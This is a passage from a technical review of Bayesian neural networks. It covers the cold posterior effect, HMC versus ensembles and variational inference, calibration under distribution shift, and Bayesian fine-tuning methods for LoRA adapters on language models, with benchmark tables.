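Izmailov and colleagues addressed the sampling problem with far more computation. Their HMC used the whole training set for every gradient and, unlike the earlier sampler, ended each move with an accept-or-reject test that corrects for the finite step size. One CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. They ran three chains from different starting points and kept 240 samples from each, which took about 60 million passes through the data in total, compared with 500 for their SGD network.

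They used no augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately. At $T=1$, HMC had better accuracy and NLL than one SGD network and an ensemble of 50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. It also shows how often each method's top answer matched that of HMC, and the accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions:

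| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Sampler of the kind Wenzel and colleagues used | 87.5% | 91.0% | 73.4% |

The ensemble matched HMC more often than mean-field variational inference did, although many researchers regard only the latter as Bayesian. The sampler in the last row came no closer to HMC than the ensemble did, which weakens the claim that such samplers are accurate enough for evaluating the posterior.

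HMC beat SGD when both were trained under the same restrictions, including no data augmentation, but in practice people would not train an image classifier that way. SGD reached 83.4% without augmentation. The network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2%, more than HMC, although it also had more training images and a slightly different design.

### What differed between the two studies

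Izmailov and colleagues suspected augmentation. They reran the earlier study's own code on CIFAR-10, switching augmentation on and off:

| | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Replacement normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Replacement normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

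Cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not, regardless of normalisation, and NLL showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that augmentation causes most of the effect on CIFAR-10, although the comparison covers only two temperatures. The reason is less clear. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmentation gives the network more data, so the posterior ought to be narrower. In their theoretical analysis, Wenzel and colleagues treat altered copies of an image as versions of one observation, which implies that the number of data points should stay the same.

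Data augmentation cannot explain why the two studies disagree on IMDB, because neither used it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got the best accuracy and NLL at $T=1$. Their sampler differed from that of Wenzel and colleagues, and so did their prior variance, which was 1/40 or less instead of 1. The sampler is the more likely cause of the disagreement. When Wenzel and colleagues switched off one or both of the techniques that kept their simulation accurate, accuracy at $T=1$ on IMDB fell from 82% to between 50% and 75%, while on CIFAR-10 it barely changed. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the published IMDB code with its default settings, they got 85.5% at $T=1$, compared with about 81% in the original paper. They did not establish what caused this gap, so the original IMDB result is only weak evidence that the exact posterior predicts poorly.

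### Did HMC cover the posterior?

Any finite HMC run can miss part of the posterior, and all three chains might have missed the same important region. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation across chains with the variation within each. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, so one chain covered nearly the same range of predictions as all three. Some individual weights had very large ratios, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space, but this need not affect predictions because many weight settings compute the same function.

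The check can't detect a region that no chain visited, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. One chain's top prediction also differed from that of the other two combined on 6% of the test images. HMC is therefore an imperfect reference, but its error is much smaller than its 15% disagreement with a single SGD network.

### Corrupted images

The failure on CIFAR-10-C is harder to dismiss because it comes from the most accurate sampling available. HMC had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods on these corrupted images of familiar objects, and at high levels of corruption a single SGD network beat the average of 720 HMC samples. HMC was still slightly better than the ensemble at using low confidence to detect photographs of unfamiliar objects.

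Izmailov and colleagues traced the problem to the individual samples. A typical draw from the posterior fits the training data less well than an SGD solution. Averaging makes up for this on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with heavy noise, SGD was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample about 20%. At $T=0.001$, HMC performed about as well as SGD. They concluded that the good results of approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation. This complicates the case for better approximations, because people often want Bayesian uncertainty for unfamiliar data.

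### Later explanations

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the way people build datasets explains the effect. Suppose a photograph enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. If each gives the label with probability $p$, all three do so with probability $p^3$, which is the likelihood sharpened at $T=1/3$. The missing probability is the chance that curators reject the photograph, so no impossible event is needed to account for it. But a temperature of 0.01 would require 100 people to agree, so curation alone is unlikely to explain results at the lowest temperatures.

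Adlam, Snoek and Smith proposed a related explanation in 2020, that the usual models assume too much label noise. CIFAR-10 labels are almost always right, but a standard classifier has no separate noise parameter to reflect this. If the true noise variance in the two-weight example were 0.1 instead of the assumed 1, sharpening the likelihood at $T=0.1$ would give exactly the right posterior. In 2022, Kapoor and colleagues added an explicit noise parameter to classifiers and matched or exceeded the gains from tempering without lowering the temperature. They also argued that augmentation softens the likelihood, which would connect this explanation with the CIFAR-10 results.

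The evidence on priors is mixed. Fortuin and colleagues found that better priors can reduce the cold posterior effect, but Izmailov and colleagues beat SGD with every prior variance they tried, and changing the shape of the prior moved IMDB accuracy by less than one percentage point. Noci and colleagues showed in 2021 that artificial curation, data augmentation or a bad prior could each produce the effect alone. So a study that removes one cause and still finds the effect doesn't contradict a study that blamed that cause.

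Yijie Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), includes a paper arguing that these causes matter only when they lead to underfitting, where the posterior at $T=1$ fits the data less well than the model could. This is consistent with the weak performance of individual HMC samples. But underfitting is what the causes have in common, so finding it doesn't show which one is responsible in a given network.

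The effect also appears outside supervised learning. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found it in deep Q-learning, where a network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. They used no augmentation, yet colder posteriors scored higher on a set of small video games, even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at $T=1$. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks almost closed the gap in three games. They then replaced the Gaussian likelihood with one fitted to the errors, and $T=1$ beat $T=0$ in every game but one, where the program learned nothing. However, scores at both temperatures were well below those with the improved prior alone, so this is poor evidence that a correct likelihood removes the effect.

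Finally, an approximation can produce the effect even when the prior and likelihood are correct, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. In the two-weight example, cooling the mean-field Gaussian to $T=2/3$ reduces its variance for the sum of the weights from 1 to the exact value of 2/3, which corrects the prediction at $(1,1)$.

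The error can grow greatly with the number of weights. For example, a model might have 1,000 weights, the same prior and noise as before, and 100 measurements at a single input vector of length 1 with components of equal size. The exact variance of the prediction there is 0.01, but the mean-field variance is 0.91, close to the prior's 1. Matching the exact variance would take a temperature of about 0.01, although nothing is wrong with the model. Odgers and colleagues found a similar pattern in two small neural networks, where the wider one was less certain near its training data, but they call this evidence preliminary.

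This mechanism could explain some of the gains from cooling in variational methods, but not the gains seen with samplers, which do not assume independent weights. A single temperature also does not correct the approximation everywhere. At $(1,-1)$ in the two-weight example, the mean-field variance is too small, and matching the exact posterior there requires $T=2$.

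## How reliable is the uncertainty these methods give in practice?

Approximate Bayesian methods usually make a network less overconfident than ordinary training does, but deep ensembles or a simple rescaling of the outputs often work just as well. A 2019 comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, put researchers in the field in the position of having to defend the Bayesian methods. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained networks on clean data and tested them on data that differed from it by increasing amounts. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used rotated digits, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks.

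The methods compared included mean-field variational inference, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, so repeated runs give different predictions. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's scores by one number chosen on held-out data, and is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior.

Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew, and that good calibration on clean data did not predict it on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on clean data but did worse than other methods as the shift increased. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Variational inference was promising on the small image sets, but they struggled to get it to work on ImageNet. They did not test Laplace or SWAG.

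### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov replied that ensembles should count as Bayesian in this comparison. Draws from one basin make similar predictions, so after the first few, each new draw adds little to the average, while a network from another basin adds more. Several separately trained networks can therefore come closer to the full Bayesian average than a Gaussian fitted in one basin, even though nobody designed ensembles to approximate that average.

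One test used a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for 200 HMC chains to serve as the reference. Averaging 50 separately trained networks came closer to that reference than a single variational fit, which was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. Drawing more samples from the variational Gaussian did not remove the difference.

MultiSWAG combines deep ensembles with SWAG. It trains several networks, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and averages the predictions of networks sampled from all the Gaussians. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than a deep ensemble with the same number of trained networks, and the gap widened as the corruption became more severe. As with SWAG, most of the extra computation happens at prediction time.

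One could object that this answer relabels a rival method as Bayesian once it has performed better, but the two readings lead to different predictions. A method that approximates the posterior should respond only to the prior, the likelihood and the data. Suppose we train an ensemble on the two-weight example without weight decay, from starting points drawn from the prior. Gradient descent moves $w_1+w_2$ to 3 in every run and never changes $w_1-w_2$. The variance of the difference stays at 2, which matches the posterior, but the variance of the sum is 0 instead of 2/3. If the starting weights have variance 0.01 instead, the variance of the difference drops to 0.02, although the posterior is the same as before. With weight decay, every run ends at $(1,1)$, so the ensemble shows no disagreement.

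In 2020, Pearce and colleagues proposed fixing this by pulling each network towards its own draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In the two-weight example, this gives the exact posterior if each run also adds fresh noise to the label. Ordinary ensembles use neither the prior draws nor the label noise.

The HMC experiments on large networks support half of Wilson and Izmailov's answer. The ensemble agreed with HMC more often than mean-field variational inference did. But HMC handled corrupted images worse than the ensemble. If ensembles did well on these images because they approximate the posterior, HMC should have done even better, so their success under shift needs another explanation.

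### Laplace and variational inference at larger scale

Daxberger and colleagues ran the missing test of Laplace in 2021, using five datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. One task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that contributed no training data. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP estimate, and about level with temperature scaling and deep ensembles on the shifted data. It needed only one trained network. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest networks tested had only tens of millions of weights.

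Variational inference can work on large networks, although until about 2024 it was commonly believed to fail on them. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues used it to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch, as well as image networks on ImageNet. Their optimiser, IVON, learns a mean-field Gaussian with nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, the standard optimiser. It matched or beat Adam's predictive performance and gave better uncertainty estimates. This removes the practical obstacle that Ovadia and colleagues ran into, but IVON still ignores correlations between weights. Fadel and colleagues reported in 2025 that VIKING, a variational method that includes these correlations, outperformed IVON.

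Memory is a second obstacle. In *Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) limited every method to the memory needed for three copies of the weights and measured how well its uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images. They used AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their results show that a ranking of methods on one pair of datasets is a poor guide to the ranking on another. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, their compressed relative of Laplace scored 0.76, ordinary linearised Laplace 0.67, SWAG 0.48 and an ensemble 0.46. For a small network trained on handwritten digits and shown pictures of clothing, the order reversed, with the ensemble scoring 0.94 and their own method 0.26, far worse than guessing. When the unfamiliar images were from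 CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, every method scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

### Posteriors for fine-tuned language models

For language models with billions of weights, most recent work puts a distribution on only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune such models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

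$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, but with eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$ the correction has only 65,536 numbers to learn. The methods differ in where they place the distribution:

- Laplace-LoRA fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around a trained adapter and uses linearised predictions.
- BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to $A$ and learns a single value for each entry of $B$.
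- ScalaBL inserts a short vector between $B$ and $A$, with one entry per row of $A$, and learns a distribution over that vector alone.
- Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that barely changes the fit.

All of these methods treat the pretrained weights $W_0$ as certain, so their uncertainty covers only what the model should learn from the fine-tuning data, not what it learned before.

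The broadest comparison is by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), who tested these methods on the Qwen3 family of models in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They invented ScalaBL but not the other methods. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-weight model on Winogrande, a set of two-choice questions about which noun fits a gap in a sentence. The ensemble has ten adapters.

| Method | Accuracy (640 training examples) | ECE | NLL | Accuracy (10,234 examples) | ECE | NLL |
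|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.0% | 0.227 | 2.61 | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0% | 0.126 | 0.58 | 85.9% | 0.058 | 0.37 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.0% | 0.198 | 1.80 | 85.2% | 0.052 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0% | 0.189 | 0.61 | 85.9% | 0.023 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 77.1% | 0.108 | 0.61 | 85.0% | 0.035 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 0.125 | 0.65 | 82.5% | 0.023 | 0.39 |
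| TFB | 76.1% | 0.199 | 1.87 | 85.7% | 0.041 | 0.36 |

With 640 examples, plain fine-tuning is badly overconfident. Three quarters of its answers are right, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is far worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to each answer. The ensemble barely helps. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling correct most of the problem, and temperature scaling has the best NLL. With 16 times as much data, the differences between the methods nearly disappear.

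The comparison favours temperature scaling in one respect, because Samplawski and colleagues chose the temperature using 30,164 held-out labelled questions, far more than anyone with 640 training examples would have. On the larger training set, temperature scaling made both ECE and NLL slightly worse at all five model sizes they tried, probably because the held-out questions differ from the test questions.

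Earlier papers mostly tested on questions that the models could already answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks with more to learn. In one, the model picks the formula that matches a plotted curve, and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised accuracy from 67% to 97%. Plain fine-tuning was already well calibrated on this task, with an NLL of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for BLoB, 0.13 for the ensemble and 0.14 for ScalaBL. On mathematics problems with diagrams and only 1,465 training examples, ScalaBL got 58.4% right, the ensemble 57.1% and plain fine-tuning 51.3%. Temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the top answer unchanged. However, the test had only 315 questions.

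They conclude that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. Bayesian adapters help most when the model knows little about the task and training data are scarce. The extra computation is mostly at prediction time, since the sampling methods ran the whole model ten times per question. Laplace-LoRA did not, but its memory use grew steeply with model size.

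### Results from the inventors of two newer methods

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over a small matrix that controls each of the two adapter matrices, and uses an invertible transformation to make the distribution more flexible than a Gaussian. On Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the method had the highest accuracy on five of six question sets but the best ECE on only two. On the small Winogrande set, its ECE was 0.049, compared with 0.128 for temperature scaling, but its NLL was worse, at 0.79 against 0.68, so it probably still made some mistakes with very high confidence.

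Their test of distribution shift is more informative. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and measured ECE on exam questions in four other fields:

| Method | Science (familiar) | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.098 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
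| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 0.047 | 0.291 | 0.325 | 0.321 | 0.290 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.114 | 0.186 | 0.224 | 0.281 | 0.274 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.035 | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.239 | 0.176 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.164 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.129 |

A posterior helps here. In each field some Bayesian method beats temperature scaling, though not always the same one. But every method leaves a gap of at least 11 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in an unfamiliar field. Bayes by Backprop did poorly when applied to the adapters without BLoB's changes. Its accuracy on the small Winogrande set was 56.5%, compared with 68.0% for plain fine-tuning.

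Samplawski and colleagues found that Bayesian methods had less of an advantage over temperature scaling under shift. They added noise to radiology images and looked at the questions the model then got wrong. With plain fine-tuning, confidence in the wrong answers stayed high. It was much lower with BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA, but temperature scaling was competitive with them. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues had found that temperature scaling fell behind as the shift grew. The new test covers one dataset and one kind of noise, so it does not overturn the older result.

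Other work puts the distribution on weights the model already has. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, fit a Laplace approximation to the second layer of every expert after fine-tuning. On the small Winogrande set, with a Qwen model, this cut ECE from 0.312 to 0.031 and NLL from 3.15 to 0.55, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. A deep ensemble reduced ECE only to 0.247 and NLL only to 2.46.

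Two details weaken the result. Dialameh and colleagues name temperature scaling as a baseline but omit it from their main tables, although it is the method most likely to match these gains. They also state that their method has the best ECE on every benchmark with a DeepSeek model, but on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, plain fine-tuning had a lower ECE (0.101) than their method (0.115).

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

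Nearly all these figures measure a model's confidence in one of a few listed answers. This is easy to score because the model gives each option a probability and the correct option is known. But people mostly use language models to write longer text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways and one paragraph can mix true and false claims. A sentence may have a low probability only because there were other ways to phrase it.

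Lin and colleagues went partly beyond multiple choice by testing worked solutions to mathematics problems. On a model with 14 billion weights, ECE fell from 0.122 with plain fine-tuning to 0.058, compared with 0.107 for temperature scaling, and accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. On a 30-billion model, ECE fell less, from 0.090 to 0.063. But these scores measure calibration on the text of the reasoning, and a model can be well calibrated about the next word of a solution and still be poorly calibrated about whether the final answer is right.

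Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested that more directly. They wanted to estimate uncertainty about the pretrained weights, which adapter methods ignore. Laplace would need the original training data to compute the curvature, but developers rarely release that data. Substitute data make the estimated uncertainty too low on the topics they cover. The researchers therefore assumed that all weights have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so that uncertainty depends only on how strongly the answer's probability responds to small changes in the weights. In a small text classifier whose training data they had, this crude assumption gave a ranking of inputs closer to the full curvature's than any single-topic substitute did.

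They then tested whether the uncertainty estimates could distinguish a language model's wrong answers from its right ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, an estimate combining epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.63, the best of the methods they compared. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the same estimate performed close to chance. A better posterior might do better, but the multiple-choice results don't show that it would.

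Samplawski and colleagues note that the most popular alternatives use only a model's outputs, for example by asking it the same question several times or asking it to state its confidence. Their benchmark omits these methods, so it cannot show whether a posterior over adapters is worth the extra work compared with repeating the question.

### Is it worth the cost?

In *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues argue that the field looks weak because researchers mostly measure accuracy on large image and text datasets. They say Bayesian methods have more to offer in uncertainty, scientific data and active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next.

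The benchmark results support their view about small data. In an active-learning test, Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of the curve-matching task and let each method choose ten more per round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. The Bayesian methods selected questions on which their draws disagreed, while the others selected those with the most spread-out predictions. Because the methods differed in both the model and the selection rule, the test does not show that the Bayesian methods chose better examples.

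The case for Bayesian methods is weaker for large models with plenty of data. Plain fine-tuning becomes better calibrated as models and datasets grow, and Bayesian methods still multiply the computation needed for each prediction or require extra memory. On current evidence, fitting a single parameter on a validation set provides much of the reliable uncertainty at scale that researchers have promised for a decade.

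There is little evidence that Bayesian neural networks are used outside research papers. In early 2020 Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial deployment. Zhu and Laptev had described at least one borderline case in 2017, a forecasting system at Uber that used Monte Carlo dropout to put ranges around predicted values and to flag anomalies in the company's metrics. It counts only if one accepts dropout as an approximate posterior.

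In a clearer example from astronomy, Cranmer, Tamayo and colleagues used MultiSWAG in 2021 to predict when tightly packed planetary systems become unstable. Their network gives a range of times instead of a single figure, up to 100,000 times faster than a numerical simulation, and they released it in the public software package SPOCK. The problem suits the method because astronomers can check any prediction with a simulation, and can run one wherever the network is unsure.
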